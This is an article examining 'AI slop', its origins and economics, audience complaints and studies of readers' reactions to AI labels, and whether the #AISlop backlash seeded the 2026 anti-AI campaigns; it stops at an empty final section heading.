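# The #AISlop backlash and the anti-AI movement of 2026

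## AI slop, the hashtag and the claim that it started a movement

"AI slop" is the common name for content made with generative AI, usually in bulk, that its audience judges low in effort, quality or meaning. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video from a prompt, which is usually written. A typical example of slop is a minute-long cartoon in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white one. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, put the cartoon's views at 186.5 million.

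People who dislike AI slop complain about it under hashtags such as #AISlop. A number of groups also campaign to restrict AI or some of its uses. Observers loosely call them the anti-AI movement, though they share no organisation or programme. In June 2026, the British news site IBTimes UK linked the two in *From #AISlop to Parliament*, which described scattered complaints on TikTok, Instagram and X as consolidating into organised campaigns with growing political reach. Readers could easily infer a stronger claim from the headline, that the hashtag started the movement.

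### Where the word came from

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Its online use began on anonymous forums. Li and Banks searched an archive of one of them, 4chan, and the earliest use they found dates from February 2010. Through the 2010s, forum users applied the word to films and other culture that they thought lazy and interchangeable. According to Wiktionary, the internet sense may instead be short for an antisemitic term coined on 4chan in 2016, a theory linguists discussed in Language Log's *Ask LLOG*. The 2010 date makes it doubtful that this term was the original source, though it may have helped spread the word.

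In 2022 image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public, and forum users began applying the old insult "slop" to AI pictures. The Star's *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times, reported the slang's use on 4chan, in YouTube comments and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. O'Toole (2024) collected dated examples in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Rolling Stone printed "AI-generated slop" in January 2024. On 6 May the X user @deepfates predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as a term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

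The software developer Simon Willison took up that prediction two days later in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He kept the comparison with spam, arguing that just as not all promotion is spam, not all AI-generated content is slop. He applied the word to content that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who did not ask for it. His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Some people have credited Willison with adopting the term early, but he told The New York Times that he had probably come late to it. Willison, the word's best-known early promoter, also described himself as a keen user of language models, so using the word does not by itself show that someone opposes AI.

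In June 2024 it was still unclear whether "slop" would catch on outside the forums. Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense a year later. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence", and described the word's tone as "less fearful, more mocking". The American Dialect Society voted for the same word on 9 January 2026, at a meeting of more than three hundred people. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) notes that "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before. By 2025 "slop" could be used without "AI", and speakers were forming new words from it, such as "slopification".

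Slop is less clearly defined than dictionary entries suggest. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that no definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else, and offers a family resemblance instead: slop tends to look competent but lack substance, take far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and suit mass production. The Reddit users Li and Banks studied added another condition, that the audience disputes the content's worth. Two viewers can therefore disagree about whether the same video is slop, so any count of slop depends on who classifies the content.

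### Why people make it

Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, spoke to people who make AI content for side income, many of them in India, Vietnam and China. One, a stay-at-home mother, preferred it to driving passengers or delivering food because it was easy to learn, cost almost nothing and needed only a phone. Another described the method as earning from a "productivity gap" by posting far more than people who work without AI.

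*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that AI systems generate at least 6.2 billion videos a year. The estimate combines the paper's own monitoring of two services with counts that six other providers publish. One product, Grok Imagine, accounts for about 3.8 billion of the total. Many of these videos never reach a public feed, and nobody has judged how many of them are slop.

Platforms then pay for attention. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024) described an Indian influencer, Gyan Abhishek, teaching viewers to fill Facebook pages with AI pictures of starving people and collect the company's performance bonus. Abhishek put the rate at $100 per 1,000 likes and advised targeting Americans, because advertisers pay more to reach them. He was promoting the method, and his figure is imprecise. He said a picture with 700 likes had earned $100, but the stated rate would give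 $70. TikTok's programme also rewards popularity, and as of August 2026 it required 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to Li and Banks.

The third part is the recommendation system, the software that chooses what each user sees next, based largely on engagement such as likes, shares and viewing time. Li and Banks cite Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice-president, who said the company treats slop the same as content made by people. A user who lingers over a strange picture may then see more like it.

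When videos are easy to make, platforms may also receive too many to sort well. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that the difficulty of making a video used to act as a first filter for platforms. The paper describes a simulated platform in which only the amount creators produced was increased. Once output passed three to five times its old level, the system could no longer pick out the good content. The simulation's rules were chosen for illustration, so it shows one way feeds could fail but does not measure any real feed.

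There is also demand. Kommers and colleagues point out that much of what people would happily watch has too small an audience to pay for a human maker's work, but even a tiny audience is enough when production costs almost nothing.

Adavia Davis's YouTube business shows how AI-generated videos can make money. Davis, a 22-year-old American, runs five channels, and the most lucrative plays six-hour history documentaries for people to fall asleep to. AI writes the scripts, makes the pictures and reads the narration. Roytburg (2025), in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000*, reported that such a video can cost as little as $60 to make. Davis said the business had monthly revenue of $40,000 to $60,000, monthly costs of about $6,500 and about 2 million views a day.

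| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a month | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Views in a 30-day month | 60 million | 60 million |
| Revenue per 1,000 views | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Left after costs of $6,500 | $33,500 | $53,500 |
| Views that repay a $60 video | 90,000 | 60,000 |

At these rates, a six-hour video pays for itself with 60,000 to 90,000 views, and the network collects that many in about an hour. The network can still profit when most uploads fail, as long as a few succeed. Short clips earn less per view. TheWrap's *Creatorverse* put average earnings on YouTube Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos, at under 20 cents per 1,000 views. A maker of Shorts would need more than 300,000 views to recover the same $60, and so has a strong reason to spend much less.

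Davis is not typical. Roytburg saw payout records that support revenue of about $700,000 a year, but the costs are Davis's own figures, and Davis sells an online course on the business. Scores of imitators appeared within days after Davis showed the method in a video. Income also seems to be concentrated. The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that channels posting nothing but slop earn $117 million a year in advertising. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reported Kapwing's estimate for the top ten channels, $33.6 million, which would be more than a quarter of the total. The "one in five" in that headline comes from only one new account, to which YouTube showed 104 AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts. It also counts every AI-generated video as slop, while Willison's definition is narrower.

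Davis's figures date from the end of 2025, and YouTube has since changed its payment rules, so a channel starting today might not qualify for payment at all. In July 2026 YouTube clarified which videos cannot earn money but did not ban AI video, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). The rules now deny payment for AI content that follows generic templates and looks mass-produced, unless the creator adds some original insight or perspective. In December, Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) reported a further cut.

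### What a hashtag does

A hashtag is a word or phrase with a # sign in front of it. The platform turns it into a link to other public posts with the same hashtag. This makes scattered posts easier to find and lets people see that strangers share their annoyance. Journalists can also cite the hashtag in their coverage.

Anyone can use the #AISlop hashtag without asking, and nobody can expel a user from it. It has no members, demands, funds or officers, so nobody can decide on its behalf to hold a march. An organisation with a list of 5,000 email addresses can ask those people to turn up somewhere, but nobody holds such a list for #AISlop.

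Counts of posts under a hashtag are also hard to interpret. One person can post a hundred times, and many people complain without using any label. The same tag may appear on a furious complaint, a joke, or slop whose maker wants traffic. Merriam-Webster described this mixed attitude in 2025, when it said people found slop annoying and "ate it up". Organisers can use a hashtag to recruit by posting under it with a link to a petition or a meeting. If they did so with #AISlop, there should be evidence, such as posts from a campaign's account or members who remember joining through the hashtag.

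### What IBTimes UK reported

IBTimes UK named the hashtags #AntiAI, #AISlop and #StopAI, and wrote that viral videos criticising AI regularly attract millions of views. It presented three campaigns as the most visible signs of a move from online criticism to organised politics.

- Pull the Plug, in its account, is a grassroots campaign for tighter oversight of AI that lives mainly in what people share online.
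- Stealing Isn't Innovation objects to AI companies training their systems on copyrighted work without consent or payment. It had around 800 signatories, among them members of the band R.E.M.
- ControlAI wants stronger safeguards on advanced AI, and said that more than 100 UK parliamentarians from several parties supported it.

The argument about reach rests on two viral videos. One, with more than 300,000 views, shows a humanoid robot in a role-play that "shoots" a person with a fake gun. The other, a TikTok compilation with more than 2.2 million likes, is about people using Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. IBTimes UK linked both videos to Pull the Plug but did not report that the campaign had made or posted either.

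Neither example is about slop. The robot clip raises a fear of machines that act without understanding, and the compilation concerns abuse of identifiable victims. A deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, can do harm because it is well made. The other posts that IBTimes UK associated with Pull the Plug covered deepfakes again, as well as data centres' energy use and lost jobs. According to the article, the artists object to what goes into AI systems rather than to the output that people call slop.

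#AISlop itself appears in the headline and once in the text, in the list of hashtags. IBTimes UK gave no number of posts or users for it, no date of first use and no trend over time. It named no organiser who started the tag or recruited through it, and quoted no campaigner who had come to politics by way of slop. The only person it quoted was an illustrator, A. Smith, who wanted concern to "move beyond social media reaction and towards legal protections". The article also cites TikTok's labels on AI-made media and Chinese labelling rules as responses to the growing visibility of AI content, without evidence that any of the three campaigns brought them about. What remains is a coincidence in time: people were complaining online, and campaigns were gaining support.

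### Three claims inside one verb

The claim that the slop backlash "seeded" the movement combines at least three separate claims, and evidence can support one while contradicting another. They may also be true of some campaigns but not others, since a musicians' petition and a parliamentary lobby may have different origins.

**The complaint about AI slop came before the groups.** Forum users were calling AI pictures slop after the image generators of 2022 came out, and the word reached a general audience during 2024 and 2025. The backlash cannot have started a campaign that was already running before then, although it might have helped that campaign grow later. Even when the complaint came first, that is weak evidence that it caused a campaign, because the spread of generative AI could have produced both separately.

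**Complaints about slop gave the groups their members or their message.** This claim can be tested against founders' and members' accounts of how they became involved, how campaigns recruit, and what they demand. The backlash can bring a group supporters without shaping its message. For example, someone tired of AI cat videos might sign a petition about human extinction that never mentions slop. The claim fails for a group if its members came mostly through trade unions, professional networks or older campaigns and its demands don't mention slop.

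**The claim that the groups would have been weaker without the complaint about slop** can only be tested indirectly, because nobody can rerun 2025 without the slop. Evidence for it would include campaigns gaining members or money soon after surges of anger about slop, or supporters ranking slop high among their reasons for joining. It would count against the claim if opposition to AI grew just as strong where slop hardly came up, for instance among people fighting a data centre near their homes.

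## What people objected to in AI slop

If the campaigns took their message from complaints about slop, their demands must overlap with those complaints. The fullest record of the complaints comes from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. Li and Banks searched six subreddits for posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" and found 516, dating from January 2023 to 7 October 2025. Three of the subreddits are about YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The other three collect AI content, including AI's mistakes and slop from Facebook.

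Zhixin Li read each item, looked at the picture or video under discussion and noted every separate idea in the text. Li then grouped the ideas without starting from a fixed list, and Jaime Banks reviewed the groups. They settled on four themes.

| Theme | Items | What the items contained |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Visual errors (108), cruelty and other immoral scenes (92), incoherent stories (63), falsehoods (39), lack of a human maker (35) |
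| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Crowded, repetitive feeds (43), worsening platforms (41), loss of control (30), suspicious likes and comments (19) |
| User resistance | 103 | Blame for particular people (60), warnings of wider harm (25), attempts to avoid or fight slop (24) |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

One comment could raise several points, so the figures add up to more than 516. About six in ten items mentioned a defect in the content.

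These views come from people who cared enough about slop to discuss it on Reddit and who used that exact phrase. People who wrote "AI spam" or complained only to friends are missing. One of the forums, r/aifails, is about AI's mistakes, which probably raises the count of visual errors. Li did the coding alone, and another reader might have sorted the items differently. The collection also stops a week after OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator whose realistic clips soon spread across social media.

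Li and Banks used the themes to define AI slop as AI-generated content that has defects of this kind, that platforms' incentives help to spread, and that its audience contests. A video that everybody liked would not be slop by that definition, however little work went into it.

### Defects, cruelty and deception

The visual complaints were mostly about bodies. Users disliked cats with human torsos and hands, faces that blended into each other, and animals with parts from the wrong species. They also pointed out garbled writing, such as an exit sign that read "expror". They objected to stories in which characters suddenly became rich, changed location without explanation, or died and came back.

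Better tools can remove many of these errors, and Li and Banks expect some complaints may not last. Kommers and colleagues describe a problem that would remain, superficial competence, which is the first of their three typical properties of slop. An example is a work memo with perfect grammar but no substance. They are more concerned with slop that looks right, unlike the Reddit users, who complained mainly that slop looked wrong. "Shrimp Jesus", a kind of Facebook picture that merges Jesus with a shrimp, fits both descriptions because it is photorealistic and absurd.

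Written slop has fewer obvious errors. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and used the answers to build a list of measurable qualities. Li and Banks summarise these as the usefulness of the information, its quality and the style of the writing, and add that readers judged texts as more or less sloppy.

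Users also objected to cruelty, which would be no better in a perfectly drawn scene. They described kittens in a blender, distressed puppies on railway tracks, child abduction, and scenes that suggested rape. Some asked why so many slop videos involved animal abuse. Others suspected that the cute animals were there to make violent or sexual material look harmless, and a few thought they recognised disguised fetish videos.

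Users who complained about deception cited invented celebrity deaths, staged political endorsements, fake historical pictures and animals that do not exist. One wrote that their parents had abandoned prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated adverts. Better generators would reduce complaints about visual errors such as extra limbs, but would make the problem of deception worse. A campaign against deepfakes therefore shares some concerns with these 39 items, but few with the 108 about visual errors.

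### Feeds that people could not control

In 110 items, users blamed the platforms. They reported repeatedly seeing the same cat in slightly altered plots and the same advert for an AI-powered plush toy. This repetition corresponds to mass producibility, another property that Kommers and colleagues list. An automated channel can publish hundreds of odd videos, which are harder to ignore than one.

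Users were also angry that they could not stop seeing slop. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, and some had erased ten years of viewing history, but it came back. Li and Banks suggest that this happens because the button adjusts a recommendation system's estimate of a person's taste but does not let the person exclude a whole category of content.

Labels do not solve this either, because TikTok, YouTube and Meta require creators to label AI content mainly when it looks real enough to fool someone. A cartoon of a cat committing crimes needs no label. Users also noticed the same meaningless hashtag on unrelated clips, which may help slop get past filters that look for particular words. They also suspected automated accounts of inflating likes. One user found the same account posting an identical comment under two videos and collecting thousands of likes. Li and Banks recorded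 such suspicions but did not test them.

Twelve items expressed longing for an earlier internet, particularly the "old YouTube", where people had filmed things they were doing anyway. Another 60 blamed somebody, mostly creators ("sloppers" or "grifters"), advertisers and technology executives, especially Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. They put less of the blame on the software itself. This matters for the link with politics because a campaign needs people or companies to make demands of, and slop's critics had already named some.

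### Wider harms, and the case of children

Only 25 of the 516 items, about 5%, warned of harm beyond users' feeds. Users mentioned lost jobs, human creators whose work nobody would find, the loss of water and trees, damage to children, and older people who fall for fakes. One commenter objected to wasting several gallons of water "to trick a bunch of grandmas".

These complaints are the closest to what campaigners say about jobs and the environment, but they were among the least common. That counts against the idea that the movement took its message from the slop backlash, at least up to October 2025. However, people with those worries may have discussed them elsewhere without using the word "slop".

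Objections on behalf of children became much more prominent in 2026. In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, an investigation for The New York Times, Lajka described videos that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or the names of animals. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. None of the videos was longer than about 30 seconds.

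Jenny Radesky, a developmental and behavioural paediatrician, told Lajka that the videos were meaningless and existed only to capture attention. She thought that at worst they could overload a child. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist, gave the example of popular clips in which zoo animals dive into swimming pools. Either the animal or the pool could be real, but the two do not belong together, and a small child has to work out why. Barr did not think the child would learn anything about swimming or giraffes.

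Barr also said that few studies have yet examined how short videos affect young children. The experts' warnings rest mainly on what psychologists know about how children learn from slower programmes with a clear story. Even so, the American Academy of Pediatrics has advised parents to avoid AI-generated content for young children. The concern has also spread well beyond Reddit. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reported that 135 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, had signed a letter by the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

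Some critics object to the motive as much as the content. In a transcript from the US think tank Brookings (2026), a speaker described YouTubers who taught others to make money from children's attention by mass-producing nursery-rhyme videos until one became popular. The speaker found this offensive because children's attention is so important, an objection that would apply even if the videos did no measurable harm.

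### How much slop people see

Lajka's New York Times investigation also produced the best-known figure on exposure to AI slop. The journalists watched a video from a popular children's channel in a private browser, then spent 15 minutes scrolling through the YouTube Shorts that the site recommended. They repeated this over several weeks and reviewed more than 1,000 videos. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals.

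The journalists checked their classifications by looking for YouTube's own AI label and for visual errors, and by running videos through an AI detector. But the 40% comes from a single session, and Lajka gave no average for the others. A private browser also has no viewing history, so the recommendations depended heavily on the one video they had just watched. The figure shows that a toddler can go from a mainstream cartoon to a feed with a lot of AI video within minutes, but not how much of what children usually watch is AI video.

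Kapwing's estimate that one in five Shorts is AI-generated is limited because it comes from a single new account. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* also measured popularity by identifying the slop channels among each country's top 100 trending channels. In Spain, these channels had a combined 20.22 million subscribers. One person can subscribe to several channels, so this is not a count of viewers.

Counts of how many videos are produced are more reliable, but they don't measure what people see. *Measured from the feed* includes a direct count of 3.3 million public videos on Sora's feed in 54 days between February and April 2026, or about 61,000 a day. In that count, a clip that nobody opened counts as much as one with a million views. To measure exposure, researchers would need to record what a representative group of people saw over several weeks and check each video. Neither Kapwing nor The New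 York Times had such a record.

### Quality or origin?

Some people reject AI content whatever it looks like. Li and Banks found this attitude in 35 items, about 7% of the total. When someone posted an AI picture about accepting transgender children, commenters approved of the message but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another user conceded that even "Elsagate", a wave of disturbing children's videos on YouTube, involved more artistry and effort than AI slop.

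The true proportion could be higher, since someone who dislikes a picture because AI made it may then look for faults and sincerely give those as the reason. In May 2026 the anonymous conceptual artist SHL0MS tried to catch people doing this. He posted on X a detail from one of Monet's *Water Lilies*, painted around 1915 and now in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich, and attached the site's "Made with AI" label. He said he had just generated the picture with AI in the style of Monet, and asked people to explain in detail why it was inferior to a real one.

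When a prankster posted a real Monet painting and said it was AI-generated, many people believed it and criticised the painting. Dupré (2026), in *Devious Prankster Posts Real Monet Painting, Tells People It's AI-Generated*, quoted critics who found the greens muddled, the composition incoherent and the whole thing emotionless. Some called it obvious slop. One person wrote more than 700 words on its failings, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*. But the art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised a late Monet from the brushwork. The painter Kendric Tonn thought it a credible Monet, though not a top-tier one, and disagreed with those who said it lacked depth.

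The episode proves less than its fans hoped, because SHL0MS asked for faults and anyone who saw none had little reason to reply. He also did not post the same picture elsewhere under Monet's name for comparison. The 6.7 million in Lichtenberg's headline is probably the number of views, because the article contains no count of critics. The replies do show that some people will find defects in a masterpiece if they believe AI made it.

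Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average in controlled experiments with about 27,000 participants, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The *Online Appendix* to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) describes the 16 experiments, which the researchers ran between March 2023 and June 2024. In most, participants read a poem or story that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that AI was the author, and told others that a person was. Everyone rated the same texts, so a consistent difference between the groups had to come from what they believed about the author.

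In one experiment with 2,753 readers, the label reduced enjoyment modestly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Enjoyment differed by about as much between a story about a grandmother and one about a fair.

Readers also penalize good human work when they think it came from a machine. In one of the experiments, which closely resembles the Monet prank, researchers told some of the 1,572 readers that an AI model had written five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. Those readers rated the stories 0.39 points lower for appeal than readers who believed a person had written them.

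In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. They gave each of 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story had a label naming a human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. Readers rated the story and guessed how long the author had spent on it.

| Label | Average rating, out of 7 | Typical guess at writing time |
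|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| No label | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The two results can be reconciled. In Todasco and Cesare's study, stories labeled as human-written scored 0.20 points higher than those labeled as AI-written. This gap of about 4% is close to the average in the larger study, but they had too few participants to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. However, stories without a label scored lowest, which is hard to explain if readers simply mark AI down. People with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend a story when they thought AI had written it, while people who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

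The label had a far larger effect on guesses about how long a story took to write. The remaining property that Kommers and colleagues list, asymmetric effort, concerns the work that AI saves. People seem to care about this work, since readers who thought a story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, even among those who believed AI wrote it.

Raj and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with 2,753 readers. When they adjusted the ratings for how much effort people thought had gone into the story, stories with the AI label scored slightly higher than the others. Across their studies, though, the most consistent explanation was that readers found AI work less authentic. Neither finding establishes cause, since someone who enjoys a story may then credit its author with more effort and sincerity. But people who object to something because AI made it may often be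 objecting to the lack of work behind it.

In 2024 a blogger showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, without saying which were which, and asked them to pick out the human-made ones and name a favourite. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median participant got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

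Among the participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. AI pictures made up 52% of the set, so these critics avoided them only slightly. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't hypocritical, since a person can dislike AI art in general and still love an exceptional example. Participants also named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they already believed were human-made. The study found a link between liking a picture and believing a human made it, but its results don't show which comes first.

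Together these studies indicate that people care whether AI made something, apart from how good it is, but usually not much. None of the studies used typical slop. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and the texts were competent short pieces. A penalty of around 6% on a decent story is unlikely to explain the disgust at kittens in a blender, and it doesn't explain the anger at a feed where the "not interested" button has no effect. The simplest reading of most of the Reddit complaints is that people objected to the things they said they objected to.

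### People who enjoy slop, and people who defend it

Reddit users also said they enjoyed slop in 68 of the 516 items, about 13%. Some found the cats cute, and one praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as high-quality slop. Others felt guilty about enjoying it, or enjoyed it because it was so disturbing. The sample only includes people who chose to write about "AI slop", so the proportion among ordinary viewers could be quite different.

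Some makers complain that the word "slop" dismisses their work. On Reddit, they argued that a piece can combine AI output with many hours of human labour, and asked why one tool should disqualify it. The experiments lend them some support. When Raj and colleagues told readers that a person had written a prize-winning story with the help of AI, its appeal rating fell by 0.39 points, the same drop as when they said that AI had written it alone.

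Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher who makes AI videos for children in Pakistan, defended the content itself, telling Lajka that television and other children's channels also rely heavily on visual effects. This is a fair reply to the complaint about distraction, but it does not answer the experts' point that small children need a story they can follow. The Costa Rican artist who works as Allanweird has gone further and adopted the insult. Schrader (2026), in *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit*, reported that he runs a "SLOP ART" movement and credits a ChatGPT persona as his partner.

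Kommers and colleagues make the fullest case for taking slop seriously as culture. They compare it with kitsch, the cheap commercial art that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939 as a formulaic imitation of real art. Greenberg's examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures. Americans now treat many of those songs as classics, and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues also argue that people can find meaning in inferior material. Someone may use a picture of themselves walking on the moon to express a state of mind, and a family may love a clip of a relative dancing that would bore anyone else.

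The art curator Francesco D'Isa objects to the term itself because it implies that AI is inherently worse than a medium such as painting. In his view, most human culture has "always been slop", and the works people still admire are the few that survived from a mass of derivative, boring ones. By this argument, the fair comparison for an average AI picture is the average painting of Monet's time, which hardly anybody remembers, rather than a Monet.

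D'Isa has a good answer to the charge that AI produces mostly bad art, and the history of kitsch is a reason not to assume that critics' first judgements will last, but much of the anger on Reddit was not about art. Unlike a dull painting in 1900, slop kept appearing to people who had repeatedly asked not to see it, and its makers could produce another thousand pieces by the evening. The possibility that a few of today's videos may look charming in fifty years doesn't help a parent now. Li and Banks cite other scholars who make a related objection to Kommers and colleagues, that defending slop as culture can overlook its social harms, its threat to privacy and the damage to communities of human artists.

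## How complaint spreads online and how much of it becomes action

Annoyance at AI slop has to go through several steps before it puts pressure on anyone. An event gives people something to complain about, someone reposts the content with a joke, and recommendation systems show the joke to strangers. Some of those strangers join a forum where people discuss the subject every day. Eventually a member proposes an action, and a few people take part. People can drop out at every step, and researchers have measured the later steps much better than the early ones.

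### Triggers, jokes and feeds

Complaints about slop come in bursts. *What the Rise of AI Slop Means for Marketers* (Gaillot and Amarotti, 2025) used software from the monitoring company Meltwater to count mentions of "AI slop" on social media, forums, blogs and news sites. There were more than 461,000 in 2024 and about 2.4 million between January and 20 November 2025. Mentions jumped in late March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and users flooded social media with imitations of films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They rose by 87% in October, when critics accused Taylor Swift of using AI images to promote an album.

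A single advert can have a similar effect. Von Mensenkampff (2025) used data from Visibrain, another monitoring company, to count more than 475,000 mentions of "AI slop" on X, Instagram, TikTok and Threads in 30 days. The peak, over 37,000 posts, came on 11 December, after McDonald's had already withdrawn an AI-generated Christmas advert in the Netherlands.

Mockery helps spread the complaint. Briefly's *AI 'slop' is transforming social media* describes a Facebook picture of bearded boys sitting in a busy road with a birthday cake, in the pouring rain. One had no hands and only one foot, and the picture received nearly a million likes and heart emojis. A man named Theodore started an X account called "Insane AI Slop" to mock such pictures, and other people began writing to him. An account like this gives scattered complaints a regular audience, but it also shows the slop to people who would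 otherwise have missed it.

Recommendation systems may then promote the joke for the same reason they promoted the slop, though nobody has measured how often this happens. *AI-Generated Content Is Killing Brand Trust* (2026), a study by Brand24, a third monitoring company, put the combined reach of posts containing the word "slop" in May 2026 at 221.8 million, or nearly 2,800 per post. That total probably counts many people more than once, but it suggests that most people who see the complaint don't join in.

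### Nobody has counted the hashtag

IBTimes UK reported #AISlop on TikTok, Instagram and X, but nobody appears to have published a count of its posts on any of them. The monitoring companies mostly count the phrase "AI slop" or the word "slop", and Li and Banks also searched for the phrase. Researchers who collect posts from TikTok and Instagram have looked for AI content rather than complaints about it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) studied how the platforms label AI content, gathering posts with 20 keywords that included "madewithai", "deepfake" and "storm" but not "aislop". *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined AI images and automated accounts on the same two platforms.

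The Brand24 study has the closest thing to a count of #aislop, reporting 399 uses in May 2026 among 228,200 online mentions of AI-generated content. Those mentions included about 79,700 posts with the word "slop", around 200 for every use of the hashtag. Brand24 did not break the 399 down by platform. It also gave two totals for #aigenerated, 564 and about 1,500, so the #aislop figure may cover only part of the collection. Even if the true number were three times as high, the hashtag would appear in fewer than 2% of the posts that used "slop".

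Companies that sell social media monitoring to brands differ widely on how much of the talk about "AI slop" is negative. Visibrain classed 28.9% of mentions as negative, Brand24 found that three in four uses of the term were negative, and Brandwatch put the proportion at 82%, excluding posts whose tone it had not classified. Their counts all show that complaints about slop grew a great deal during 2025, but they give little reason to think that many people found one another, or a campaign, through the hashtag itself.

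### Posts in place of an organisation

People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each would benefit anyway and can leave the effort to others. The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965. Trade unions and political parties deal with it through members, dues and paid organisers. One theory is that scattered online posts can do some of an organisation's work.

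Bennett and Segerberg (2012), in *The Logic of Connective Action*, argued that digital media allow another route to collective action. Cao (2016), reviewing their later book of the same name, noted how strongly the title resembles Olson's. In connective action, people post about a cause to express something about themselves, so nobody has to persuade them to contribute. Their friends adapt the message and pass it on, and the platform's links and hashtags coordinate the activity. This works best with a theme that anyone can make personal, such as "We are the 99 per cent", the slogan of the Occupy protests of 2011. Sometimes organisations supply the theme and the tools from the background, but a crowd can also manage with hardly any formal organisation.

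#AISlop has the personal quality that the theory calls for. A parent can attach it to a cartoon, an illustrator to a stolen style and a bored user to a picture of a shrimp. But the Occupy slogan came with a place to go, a camp in a square, and #AISlop has none.

Critics doubt that crowds organise themselves as freely as the theory implies. The sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo studied the protests of 2011 and found that a few activists, who ran the main social media pages, had steered supposedly leaderless crowds. Zeynep Tufekci, another sociologist, accepts that online networks can gather a crowd quickly. But she argues that movements that grow this way skip the slow work of learning to make decisions together, and often get stuck when they need to negotiate or change tactics.

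### Forums that outlast the scandal

The best evidence on the later steps comes from Reddit. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, dating from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 15 June 2026. Four are large general forums about AI, such as r/ChatGPT. The other 21, which the paper calls polarised, are devoted to the quarrel over AI. Fifteen of these oppose AI, four support it and two host debates between the sides. The polarised forums supplied 166,045 of the posts.

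The researchers had first considered searching for terms such as "AI slop", "luddite" and "clanker", an insult for robots. In a trial on 382 posts from the polarised forums, that search kept only 113. People often expressed their side through a picture, a joke or their choice of forum. Counts of the phrase "AI slop" are therefore likely to miss much of the complaint. This applies to both the monitoring companies' figures and Li and Banks's sample.

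After removing deleted, empty and very short posts, Zhang and colleagues found 124 posts in the polarised forums in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026, 38 times as many. Supporters of AI wrote some of them, so the increase reflects growth in the whole argument, not only in the opposition. One forum, r/antiai, accounts for more than a quarter of the raw total. It received 47,035 posts in 15 months, starting in March 2025.

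March 2025 was also the month of the Ghibli imitations. Posts rose by 141% in the polarised forums and by 43% in the general ones. The opening of r/antiai that month may explain part of the jump, but the controversy may also be why people needed a new forum. Other large increases had little to do with slop. Posts in the polarised forums rose by 317% in January 2023, from only about 30, when artists and the picture agency Getty Images took legal action over copyright. They rose by 51% in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model.

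Three of the 15 anti-AI Reddit forums in the study have "slop" in their names, the largest being r/aislop and r/FacebookAIslop. Those three received 23,512 posts, about a fifth of the total. Members of the other forums complain about slop too, but most are in forums whose names reject AI in general or AI art in particular.

### About one post in a hundred
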